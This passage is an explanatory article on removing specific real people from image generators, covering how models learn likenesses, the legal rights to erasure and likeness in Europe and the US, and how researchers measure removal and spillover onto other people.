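# Removing specific real people from generative models without damaging how other people are shown

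## What does it mean to remove one person from a generator?

An image generator is a model that makes new pictures after training on a very large collection of existing images, usually photographs with captions from the web. Many of those photographs show real people, and a generator can often draw a well-known person convincingly when a user types their name. Removing someone from a generator means stopping it from producing that person's likeness (the features people recognise them by, chiefly face and voice) while it continues to depict everyone else as before. Researchers who do this by altering a trained model call it identity unlearning. It is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned something, without retraining it from scratch.

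Suppose the British actor Thandiwe Newton wrote to the makers of Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator, and asked that it stop producing her face. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, hold that every public generator should be able to do this. Whether the law requires it is a separate question. Newton would be the target person, and everyone else, from her co-stars to strangers who look a little like her, would be the retained people. The makers could respond to her request in at least three quite different ways because of how a generator gets from a name to a face.

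### From a name to a face

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. During training, a program compresses a captioned picture into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$. A neural network receives the noisy grid $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error

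$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

over an enormous number of pictures. After that, the network can start from pure noise, with no picture underneath, and take a little away at each step until what remains fits the caption. A decoder then expands the grid into a full-size image.

An image generator first splits a prompt such as "a photo of Thandiwe Newton" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns each token into a list of numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. In CLIP, the numbers for one token can also carry information about other words in the prompt. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers for the word "puppy" with those for the end-of-text marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. A person's name affects the numbers for other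 tokens in the same way, so removing only the numbers for the name's own tokens may leave enough information to produce the person's face.

The encoded prompt steers the picture through layers called cross-attention. From the half-formed picture, each layer computes queries $q$, one for each patch. From the encoded prompt it computes keys $k$ and values $v$, one pair for each token. It then compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

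$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,k^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A\,v$$

Here $d$ is a scaling factor, and the softmax turns each patch's scores into weights that add up to one. A patch whose query matches the key for "Newton" therefore gets most of its attention output from the value for "Newton". This repeats at every denoising step.

A generated portrait starts to resemble a specific person only late in the generation process. Lu and colleagues give the example of two actors, Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. A portrait of either begins as a vague outline that could become anybody, and the details that distinguish one from the other appear after a turning point. An edit that disturbs the early steps can therefore damage portraits of everyone named Paul.

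### How a person comes to be in the model

An image generator draws a person without looking up a photograph. When Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognisable Obama who did not closely match any training picture. This is usually what happens, because training spreads the ability to draw a person across the model's weights and leaves no stored portrait that an engineer could find and delete.

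*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many pictures of a person a model must be trained on before it can reproduce their likeness. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, the researchers counted each person's pictures in LAION, the public collection used to train Stable Diffusion, generated 1,000 images from each name, and used a face recogniser to compare the results with real photographs of that person. Resemblance jumped at between 234 and 527 pictures, depending on the model and the group. The estimate comes from comparing different people, since the researchers did not retrain a model with more or fewer pictures of the same person. It also treats every picture as equally useful, which they doubt. Still, when 15 people rated the likenesses, their ratings agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time.

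A few hundred pictures is not many, and a model can also reproduce some people by memorising a single photograph. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with only the name of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, it returned a near-copy of her Wikipedia portrait, which was in the training set. The two images differed by 0.031, on a scale where heavy JPEG compression alone accounts for about 0.02. Lotz is a public figure, as is everyone whose picture the team chose to print, but she is far less famous than Obama. The team also searched for copies of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training set, with 500 attempts at each. They found 94 near-copies by the distance measure, and 109 including those they spotted by eye. Recognisable people were the main subject of 58% of them.

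Copying on that scale is rare, and in Stable Diffusion it mostly affected pictures with at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training set. But duplication is not strictly necessary, because the same team recovered three training pictures from Imagen, a larger Google model, even though none of them had duplicates. A person whose one widely shared portrait appears on a thousand web pages could be in a model without being famous in any usual sense.

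### Generators that need no name

Other generators take a face as their input, so there is no name to remove.

One kind of generator rebuilds a face from a photograph. Researchers have mostly studied this with GANs (generative adversarial networks), an older design than diffusion. An encoder $E$ compresses the photograph $x$ into a latent code $w = E(x)$, a set of numbers from which the generator $G$ can redraw the face as $\hat{x} = G(w)$. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LEGATO*, define removal as making the target person's code yield somebody else while preserving the model's ability to generate other people. The person in the photograph need not have been in the training data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SUGAR*, ran some of their removal tests on celebrity portraits from outside their generator's training data.

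Another kind of generator takes its input from a face recogniser. A recogniser such as ArcFace turns a photograph of a face into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The lists are similar for photographs of the same person and dissimilar for photographs of different people. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) adapts Stable Diffusion to draw faces from these lists. The prompt is always "photo of a … person", and the embedding fills the gap where a word would go. The text encoder, cross-attention and denoising then run much as before. The team tested the model on 400 real faces and 500 synthetic ones. It redrew the synthetic faces too, although they belong to no real person and so cannot have appeared in the training photographs.

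The portrait apps that concern Shi and colleagues combine the two approaches to input, taking the face from a photograph the user uploads and the scene from a typed prompt.

### Three things the request could mean

The makers of Stable Diffusion could respond to Newton's letter by deleting her photographs from the training data, changing the model so that it cannot draw her, or having the service refuse any prompt that contains her name. Any one of these can succeed completely while the other two fail.

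Blocking the name is the easiest approach to implement and to get around. Verma and colleagues noticed Thandiwe Newton because the model drew her far better than it drew other people with similar numbers of pictures. They had found only 172 pictures under "Thandiwe Newton", well below the threshold for celebrities, but another 12,177 were under "Thandie Newton", the spelling she used for most of her career. The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same vector (a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical direction). A block on "Thandiwe Newton" would catch every prompt with that spelling, but a user who left out the "w" would still get her face.

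Deleting a person's photographs could also fail if their likeness remains in the backgrounds of other people's photographs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with CommonCanvas, a generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own holiday photos from Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces something very like him.

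A model can also be unable to draw someone by accident, when nobody has altered or removed their photographs or name. Cacee Cobb, another celebrity Verma and colleagues studied, appears in 706 training pictures, about twice the threshold, but Stable Diffusion draws her badly from her name. She is alone in only six of the pictures, and the researchers guess that the other people around her kept the model from connecting her name with the right face. If Cobb objected to the use of her photographs in training, the poor likeness would not address her objection, since all 706 are still in the collection.

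Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns what went into the model, from suppression, which concerns what comes out. They argue that neither guarantees the other, and the three cases above support this. Most of the methods that researchers call unlearning for generators are suppression, because they change what the model draws without changing its training history.

### Why retraining is the standard, and what it leaves behind

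A developer can remove every photograph of the target person from the training data, discard the old model and train a new one from scratch. The removed photographs then cannot have influenced the new model's weights. Researchers call this exact unlearning, or the gold standard, and they often describe faster methods as attempts to approximate its result.

Retraining a model to remove one person is expensive. Lu and colleagues estimated that retraining Stable Diffusion would take more than 150,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Nasr and colleagues put the cost of retraining a single large model at millions of dollars. Verma and colleagues estimated that finding one person's threshold by repeated retraining would cost about 10 million dollars; a search over 100,000 pictures that halves the range each time needs some 17 models, or roughly 600,000 dollars each. These estimates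 do not quite agree, but any of them is a lot to spend on one person's request. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could save up requests and retrain for many people together, though those people would have to wait.

The photographs are also hard to find. In LAION, a person named in a caption appears in the picture only about 60% of the time, and many pictures show people whom no caption names. Face recognisers help, but they make mistakes. Someone also has to decide which photographs to remove. These might include a family photograph in which four relatives don't object to staying, or a street scene in which the target person is walking past.

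Even if the developer manages all this, the new model may still produce the face, because its general skill can make up for the missing examples. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted telephone number, which a model trained on many other numbers could still generate simply because it can generate numbers. Faces are a stronger case, since a user can supply the missing information by uploading a photograph. In early trials with small pictures, Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues found that a model trained on 70,000 face pictures kept a person's identity poorly, while one trained on about 4 million pictures of some 200,000 people did well. The ability to redraw a face from its embedding seems to come from the number of other people in the training data, so removing one person out of 200,000 would hardly weaken it. A retrained generator might therefore return a stranger for "Thandiwe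 Newton", but with an attachment that accepts photographs, it could draw her from any film still.

The target person also can't prevent this by protecting her own pictures. Some software adds invisible changes to a photograph to confuse generators, but Shi and colleagues argue that it works only if every picture of the person is protected. She can't protect old pictures that are already in circulation or new ones that strangers take.

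A smaller difficulty concerns the retained people. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the pictures, so two models trained on identical data can give noticeably different results for the same prompt. Even the gold standard would therefore not show everyone else exactly as the original model did.

### A person as a region

The uploaded photograph works because this kind of generator represents a face as a position. ArcFace's embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions, and the angle between two of them measures how different the faces are. Photographs of Newton smiling, in profile and twenty years ago give slightly different points that lie close together, and the patch of the sphere around them represents Newton. To remove someone, *PIU* (Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) targets the whole "local identity region", including points between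 the known photographs that don't correspond to any existing photograph.

GAN latent codes have a similar geometry. Nguyen and colleagues describe an identity as an offset from the average face, $w_{id} = w - \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average code. Every direction away from the average leads to a possible face, whether or not the training data included that person. Deleting someone's photographs therefore does not empty their region of the latent space, because the generator fills it in from nearby faces.

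This is also why removing one person can damage how other people are shown. The region has no natural edge, and other people's faces surround it. Where a recogniser draws the edge depends on its match threshold, the score above which it treats two faces as the same person. When Nguyen and colleagues removed people from their generator, faces with codes close to the removed ones were the most likely to deteriorate, and distant ones were usually undamaged. In a text-driven model, neighbours need not look alike. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, point out that a shared profession or social setting also puts people close together in the encoded prompt, so removing Barack Obama could damage images of Joe Biden.

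### What would count as success

First, the generator must stop producing the target person, whatever kind of input it receives. Lu and colleagues ask that an edit work on synonyms as well as the exact target phrase, which for Newton means both spellings of her name. When the input is a photograph, the edit must also work on photographs of her that the developer never had.

The model must still depict other people as well as it did before the removal. If a user asks for Biden, or uploads a photograph of Newton's cousin, that person should be as recognisable in the result as before. Unwanted change to other people is called spillover. An average over thousands of faces can easily hide it, because the damage may be limited to a few people similar to the one removed.

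The model must also draw people in general as it did before the removal. Most prompts, such as "a nurse on a night shift" or "two men arguing in a café", name nobody. A model could pass every test on a list of celebrities and still draw a narrower range of nurses than before. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used an earlier method to remove several people at once, and the remaining faces began to look more like the average face.

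A single model has to meet all three conditions at once, because each is easy to meet alone. For example, a generator that produced only grey squares would no longer show Thandiwe Newton, but it couldn't show anyone else either.

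## What can the law oblige a model's owner to remove?

Thandiwe Newton could base her request on data protection law, which governs what organisations do with information about people, or on one of the newer laws about digital likenesses. The remedy depends on which law she uses. A court or regulator might order the model's owner to delete her photographs or the whole model, or to suppress the model's images of her. It might also order a website to take down copies already in circulation. Hardly any law requires the selective edit that identity unlearning offers.

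### The right to be forgotten

The European right to be forgotten grew out of a dispute about Google's search results for the name of Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. The results included old newspaper notices about a property auction connected with his social security debts. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a search engine can be required to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the pages lawfully and keeps them online. The person doesn't have to show that the links caused harm.

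The judges were concerned that a name search collects scattered facts into a profile anyone can read, which they thought could intrude on private life more than the original page did. They held that the person's rights usually outweigh both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page, except when the person's role in public life gives the public a stronger reason to look.

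Blocking a name in an image generator looks similar to removing links from a search for that name, since both close one route and leave everything else in place. A search for the auction could still find the notices about Costeja González, just as a prompt with the older spelling "Thandie" could still produce Newton's face. But search results are separate items, so Google can drop a link about one man and keep a link about another with the same name, whereas a name block stops prompts about both.

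The judges also relied on the newspaper and the search engine being different organisations with different justifications. The newspaper could claim protection for journalism, so the judges could leave its pages alone and still give Costeja González a remedy against Google. There is no separate publisher when one company collects photographs, trains a model on them and runs the service. The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that a name block would satisfy a request for erasure.

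Newton's fame would count against her in a case about search results. It might matter less for a generative model, because the exception protects access to information about public figures, and an invented photograph of Newton contains very little such information.

### What Article 17 gives her

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, contains the right to erasure. The UK kept a nearly identical article after leaving the EU, and that version would probably apply to a letter from Newton to Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion. The UK text, reproduced in the law firm Fieldfisher's *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, obliges an organisation to erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies.

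Some of the grounds for removal would not help Newton. One covers people who withdraw their consent, but she never gave any. Others cover data that a company collected from a child through an online service, and data that another law already requires the company to delete. She could argue that the company no longer needs her photographs once training is over, although a developer planning the next model would disagree. Her best arguments are that the company used the photographs unlawfully from the start, or that she now objects to their use. Developers who gather pictures from the web often rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis, which requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people shown. If Newton objects, the developer must stop using her photographs unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

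The right to erasure has exceptions, even when a person has a valid ground for using it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, lists freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The first could cover a satirist's picture of a politician. A public archive of press photographs might be able to keep its pictures of Newton, even if a developer who copied them had to delete the copies. If she sued the developer, the developer might need to keep its copies as evidence until the case ended.

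Compliance can create a privacy problem. To find Newton in pictures whose captions don't name her, a developer would have to run a face recogniser over everyone else's photographs too. The GDPR treats data used to identify people by their faces as especially sensitive, so the developer would need a legal justification for scanning those other people's faces.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

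Article 17 applies only to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A captioned photograph of Newton clearly qualifies. Regulators disagree about whether model weights qualify, and therefore about whether her right to erasure extends beyond the training data to the model itself.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that people can demand access, correction or erasure for what enters and leaves an AI system, but not for the language model inside it. The Commissioner reasoned that the model stores fragments such as "Mü" and "ller" rather than a name such as "Mia Müller", along with numbers that express how the fragments relate to each other. In the Commissioner's view, neither the fragments nor the numbers point to a particular person the way an IP address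 or a vehicle identification number can.

Researchers can sometimes make language models repeat their training text. Hamburg's data protection authority argued that this usually takes expertise and access to the original training data, which outsiders rarely have. Under EU case law, ways of identifying people don't count if they are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the authority thought these attacks could be both.

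This reasoning is less convincing for image generators, which the Hamburg paper did not cover. Typing "Barack Obama" into Stable Diffusion is ordinary use and takes no special skill, and anyone who knows Obama's face can check the result without seeing the training pictures. Hamburg's point about fragments applies better to image generators, since they don't store portraits either. The authority also said that engineers cannot adjust particular parameters without risking the model's overall functionality. If that were true of image generators, removing one person would always risk damaging how everyone else is shown. Experiments can test this claim.

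Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, answered questions from the Irish regulator in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. It said that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, because information can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even in purely mathematical form.

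A model passes the EDPB's test for anonymity if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The risk must be insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account any method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Regulators should consider the cost, the time and the available technology, and they may expect more of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. The developer must supply evidence that the model is anonymous.

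Stable Diffusion would probably fail this test, because it returned a near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait when prompted with only her name, and one such person is enough to fail. Removing Newton would not make the model anonymous, because other people's data could still be obtained. At most, it would settle Newton's own claim. The EDPB thought some models could never be anonymous, and gave the example of a generator fine-tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate that voice.

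The test has a gap, though, because it covers only people whose data trained the model. Arc2Face can generate pictures of someone who was not in its training data from an uploaded photograph. Data protection law still applies to the upload and the resulting picture, so that person could make demands of whoever runs the service. It is much less clear that they could demand a change to the model's weights, which hold nothing specific about them.

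### Rulings and proposals since the opinion

In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart in copyright cases about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an "infringing copy" because the model does not store or reproduce the photographs used in training. In a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI, a Munich court held that a language model's parameters contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised. The courts considered different models and different evidence. Neither decided a question of data protection, where the test is whether information relates to a person, even if nothing has been copied. A court could therefore agree with the London ruling and still find that the link from Newton's name to her face is personal data.

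Also in November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would require AI developers to remove any sensitive information, such as data about health or religion, that they find has ended up in their datasets or models by accident. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would instead have to suppress the information, keeping it out of the model's outputs. The amendment would not cover most requests like Newton's, since an ordinary portrait is not automatically sensitive data under the GDPR.

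### What a regulator could order

If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says a regulator can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing of the data, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. The regulator may consider how serious the breach was, whether retraining would fix the problem, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible.

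Elsewhere in the opinion, the EDPB lists selective editing of a model among voluntary safeguards. It suggests that developers could let people report that a model has memorised their data, and then look for unlearning techniques to deal with the report. It also mentions techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". These measures can help a developer show that its interests don't override those of the people in the data. The EDPB describes them as going beyond what the law requires, so a developer who ignored them would not necessarily be breaking it.

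Technical difficulty alone doesn't excuse a developer from complying. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". This is consistent with the later opinion if difficulty affects which remedy a regulator chooses but not whether the developer broke the law.

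Better editing methods could change what regulators are willing to order. Destroying a widely used model because it can draw one actor would probably be disproportionate, and retraining it might be too expensive. If an edit could reliably remove her for a few dollars, a regulator could order that milder remedy instead, and the developer would find it harder to object to the expense. The regulator would still have to decide how much damage to other people's likenesses to accept. The EDPB's opinion sets no limit on this, and someone else whose face came out wrong after the edit would have no obvious way to complain.

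No authority appears to have ordered a developer to remove one named person from a model's weights. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb came close to requesting this in a complaint to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The group asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it stopped producing such errors. The complaint concerns text, and accuracy more than erasure. In February 2026 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into X over sexualised pictures of real people that users had made with its Grok chatbot. That inquiry concerns a kind of picture, and it could end with Grok still able to depict everyone it can depict now.

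An order would also have limited reach over a model that people can download. The developer could delete or edit its own copy of Stable Diffusion, but thousands of copies would remain on other people's computers. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that offered its model for anonymous download may not know who downloaded it.

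### Deleting models in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to destroy entire models. One example is its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used some customers' photos to develop its face recognition technology.

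Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photographs and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent. It also had to delete the recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2023 the FTC imposed a similar requirement on Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters.

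These orders required the companies to delete whole models, so neither company had to work out how to remove one person from a model while preserving the rest. Both cases concerned recognisers, but the same remedy could apply to a generator. Newton couldn't seek this remedy herself, because the FTC decides which cases to bring. Everalbum had also broken promises to its customers, whereas a developer that takes photographs from the open web may have made no promises to the people in them.

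California went further than European regulators, who are divided on whether models store personal data. AB 1008, a 2024 law in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy act to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting personal information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote the law, was dismayed by the Hamburg paper and told Bloomberg Tax it was "fascinating" that anyone could deny that these models store private data.

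Under this definition, a generator that draws a recognisable Californian from their name could well contain that person's information. But the right to delete in the same act covers information that a business collected from the consumer. A developer that took someone's photographs from news sites could argue that it collected nothing from that person, and the act also excludes much information that is already public. AB 1008 therefore supports the argument that weights can contain personal information, but it doesn't give most people in a web-scraped training set a clear right to be removed from the model. The law also doesn't specify whether a company may respond by editing the weights, filtering the outputs or retraining.

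### Laws about likenesses

Likeness laws avoid the dispute about weights because they usually apply to a picture or recording that somebody has made or shared. Denmark has one of the broadest proposals. On 8 October 2026 its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. Stampe told the newspaper B.T., in *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. One of the bill's main aims is to make platforms remove such imitations quickly.

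The bill has taken longer than planned. It follows a political agreement of June 2025, whose parties wanted one protection for the general public and another for performers, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) gave the intended start date as 31 March 2026. By January 2026, the European Parliament's research service expected the law in July (EPRS, 2026). Denmark also had to notify the European Commission of its draft, and the Commission sent comments in February (IP Helpdesk, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026). Stampe now hopes the law will take effect at the start of 2027.

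Newton would probably have some protection under the Danish rules, because the draft that Denmark notified covered imitations of all natural persons, including foreigners. In the 2025 version that Teilmann-Lock summarises, the separate right for performers covered only citizens and residents of the European Economic Area and lasted until 50 years after the performer's death.

The Danish approach requires takedown. As EPRS explains, it gives people a legal basis for notices under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how platforms handle illegal content. A person would report the imitation to the platform and explain why it is illegal. Under the earlier draft, courts could also order someone to withdraw or destroy copies, but infringement would not be a crime, according to the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. These remedies all apply to imitations that already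 exist. A generator that can draw Newton is not itself an imitation of her, so its owner could apparently leave it unchanged while websites removed one picture after another.

A law that targets individual copies can allow exceptions that a model edit can't. The Danish bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless the result is misinformation that seriously endangers others, as reported in Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants it left to the courts, which can look at the picture and its context. An edit that removes a minister from a generator prevents both cartoonists and fraudsters from using it to depict the minister, regardless of what a court would allow.

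The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, the main US federal law in this area, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The law does not require any change to the model that generated the image.

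The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, targets what an AI system can do. It comes from an amendment to the AI Act, also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to a European Commission announcement that month. In practice, it calls for withdrawing a product or suppressing certain outputs. It doesn't depend on recognising any particular person, so a developer could block these images for everyone while leaving its model able to draw a specific person, such as Newton, in a coat.

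The NO FAKES Act, a bill that US senators reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Platforms would have to take down unauthorised replicas after receiving a notice. The bill would also cover products and services, but only those designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of specific people. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, has a comparable rule for software whose main purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission.

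A general-purpose generator such as Stable Diffusion would probably fall outside both rules, since drawing Newton is a tiny part of what it does. The rules would apply much more easily to a small add-on file that someone had trained on her film stills so that Stable Diffusion could draw her more accurately. The file's owner could comply by deleting it, which would not change how Stable Diffusion draws anyone else.

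## How can anyone tell that one person is gone and the others remain?

If a regulator ordered Stability AI to remove Thandiwe Newton from Stable Diffusion, somebody would have to check the edited model. Typing her name and looking at the results would be only a first step, because the model generates a different picture each time and pictures of Newton don't show how it now depicts anyone else. Researchers therefore generate thousands of pictures and use software to identify the people in them.

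### The standard celebrity test

Lu and colleagues introduced the usual test in 2024, along with their own removal method, MACE. *UnHype* (2026) follows the same procedure, and *FADE* (2026) adapts it to video. The test uses the Celebrity Detector from GIPHY, an online library of animated GIFs. This program finds the faces in a picture and matches them to names on a fixed list. According to GIPHY's *Practical AI Podcast* (2019), it can tell apart more than 2,300 celebrities with 98% accuracy.

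Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom the detector correctly identifies in more than 99% of portraits made by Stable Diffusion 1.4, a version from 2022. They assigned 100 to an erased group and 100 to a retained group, then edited the model to remove 1, 5, 10 or 100 people. They tested each edited model with five prompts, which asked for a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photo and a picture at a public event of a named celebrity. They made 25 pictures of every retained celebrity, 2,500 in all, and between 250 and 2,500 pictures of the erased ones.

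$Acc_e$ is the share of the erased people's pictures in which the detector's best guess is still the right name, so it should be low. $Acc_s$ is the same share for the retained people, and it should be high. Lu and colleagues combine them into one score:

$$H_c = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{1 - Acc_e} + \dfrac{1}{Acc_s}}$$

If the detector recognises erased people in 5% of their pictures ($Acc_e$) and retained people in 90% of theirs ($Acc_s$), then $H_c = 2/(1/0.95 + 1/0.90)$, or about 92%. $H_c$ is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of the two numbers it combines. A model that drew only grey squares would score 100% for removal and 0% for retention, which gives an ordinary average of 50% but an $H_c$ of zero. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an $Acc_e$ of 96.48%, an $Acc_s$ of 93.88% and an $H_c$ of only 6.79%. After MACE removed 100 people, the figures were 4.31%, 84.56% and 89.78%.

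The combined score treats the two kinds of failure as interchangeable. A model with an $Acc_e$ of 20% and an $Acc_s$ of 95% gets the same 87% as a model with 5% and 80%. The second model is much better for Newton, who appears in one picture out of 20 instead of one out of five, but the first is better for the retained people. The test also considers only the detector's first guess, so a picture passes even if Newton is the second. *SELECT* (2025) therefore also reports how often the erased person is among the top three or top five guesses.

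$Acc_s$ is an average over 100 people. If Bill Murray, one of the retained celebrities, vanished from the model and nobody else changed, it would fall by about one percentage point, so a small drop within one paper could mean that one person has disappeared. Small differences between papers mean little, because two teams got results four points apart on the unedited model with the same 100 people and the same number of pictures. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, measured 89.8%, the lower figure, and Lu and colleagues measured the higher one.

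Lu and colleagues also gave MACE the retained celebrities as people to protect during the edit. Their $Acc_s$ measures how well that protection worked, and the result could be worse for anyone who wasn't on the list. There is also little evidence on how well MACE would handle a request from one person. The single-person version of the test removes only Melania Trump, so its result depends on 250 pictures of one woman. The five-person and ten-person versions use the first people in alphabetical order, from Adam Driver to Anne Hathaway.

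### When do two pictures show the same person?

The GIPHY detector can't name anyone who isn't on its list. For other people, researchers use face verification, which compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. A recogniser scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, $a$ and $b$:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Some pairs of different people will reach the match threshold $\tau$, and the false match rate is their share:

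$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{pairs of different people with } s \ge \tau}{\text{all pairs of different people}}$$

Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the recogniser rejects more pairs that show the same person. Patrick Grother, who ran face recognition tests at the US standards institute NIST, made this point in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), saying that a single percentage can't describe a recogniser's accuracy.

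Whether a removal counts as successful can depend on the threshold. Suppose the edited model's pictures of "Thandiwe Newton" score 0.35 against real photographs of her. She counts as still present at a threshold of 0.3 but as removed at 0.4. A stricter threshold makes removal look better and retention look worse, because slightly altered pictures of Joe Biden may also fall below it. A result is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the threshold and its false match rate.

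The same face recognition threshold can work differently for different people. NIST (2017) found that false match rates vary with ethnicity, age and sex. Where false matches are common, the face recognition system may match a stranger to the target person, making a successful removal look like a failure. It may also still recognise a retained person whose face has drifted towards somebody else's, which would hide spillover.

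Testing is also less reliable when the generator and the test use the same recogniser. Arc2Face generates pictures from ArcFace embeddings, so if ArcFace is also used to check those pictures, an edit might change the test result through a peculiarity of ArcFace without making the person look different to anyone. Training can add to the overlap. Cancino Estrada and colleagues adapted an earlier removal method to Arc2Face, and its training objective includes an ArcFace comparison between the original face and the model's reconstruction.

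*The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) checks whether its results depend on using ArcFace as the judge by judging the same Arc2Face pictures again with AdaFace, a separately trained recogniser with its own threshold. The experiment covered 30 removals under each of four rules for choosing the replacement. Both recognisers ranked the rules in the same order, and retention stayed between 88.6% and 88.9%. The correlation between the removal score and the replacement's resemblance to the target person was 0.71 under ArcFace and 0.73 under AdaFace. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come only from the choice of judge. But the researchers used ArcFace to choose the replacements and make the edit, so another type of generator might behave differently.

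### Pictures without a face

If the GIPHY detector finds no face in a picture, it can't recognise anyone, so the picture counts as a successful removal. Farashah and colleagues measured how often seven removal methods produced a detectable face, using 250 pictures of erased celebrities for each method and each number of people removed. Only 66.0% to 73.6% of the pictures from ESD, one of the older methods, had a detectable face. The rate stayed above 98% for UCE and GLoCE, and was at least 96.8% for the team's own method, TEA.

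Missing faces can make a removal look more thorough than it is. If the detector recognises the target person in 6% of all pictures, but only 66% of the pictures contain a face, then it recognises the target in about 9% of those with a face. For retained people, missing faces make the method look worse, because a picture without a face counts as damage.

Newton might be happy if her name produced an empty room, but the person typing the prompt might not be. Lu and colleagues say an edited model should still produce a natural picture, ideally of the general kind requested, which here would be a person. They noticed ESD's missing faces in 2024 and reported the share of pictures with faces alongside $H_c$. A reader given only $H_c$ can't tell whether the edit replaced a person or broke the portraits.

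### Removing people the model could never draw

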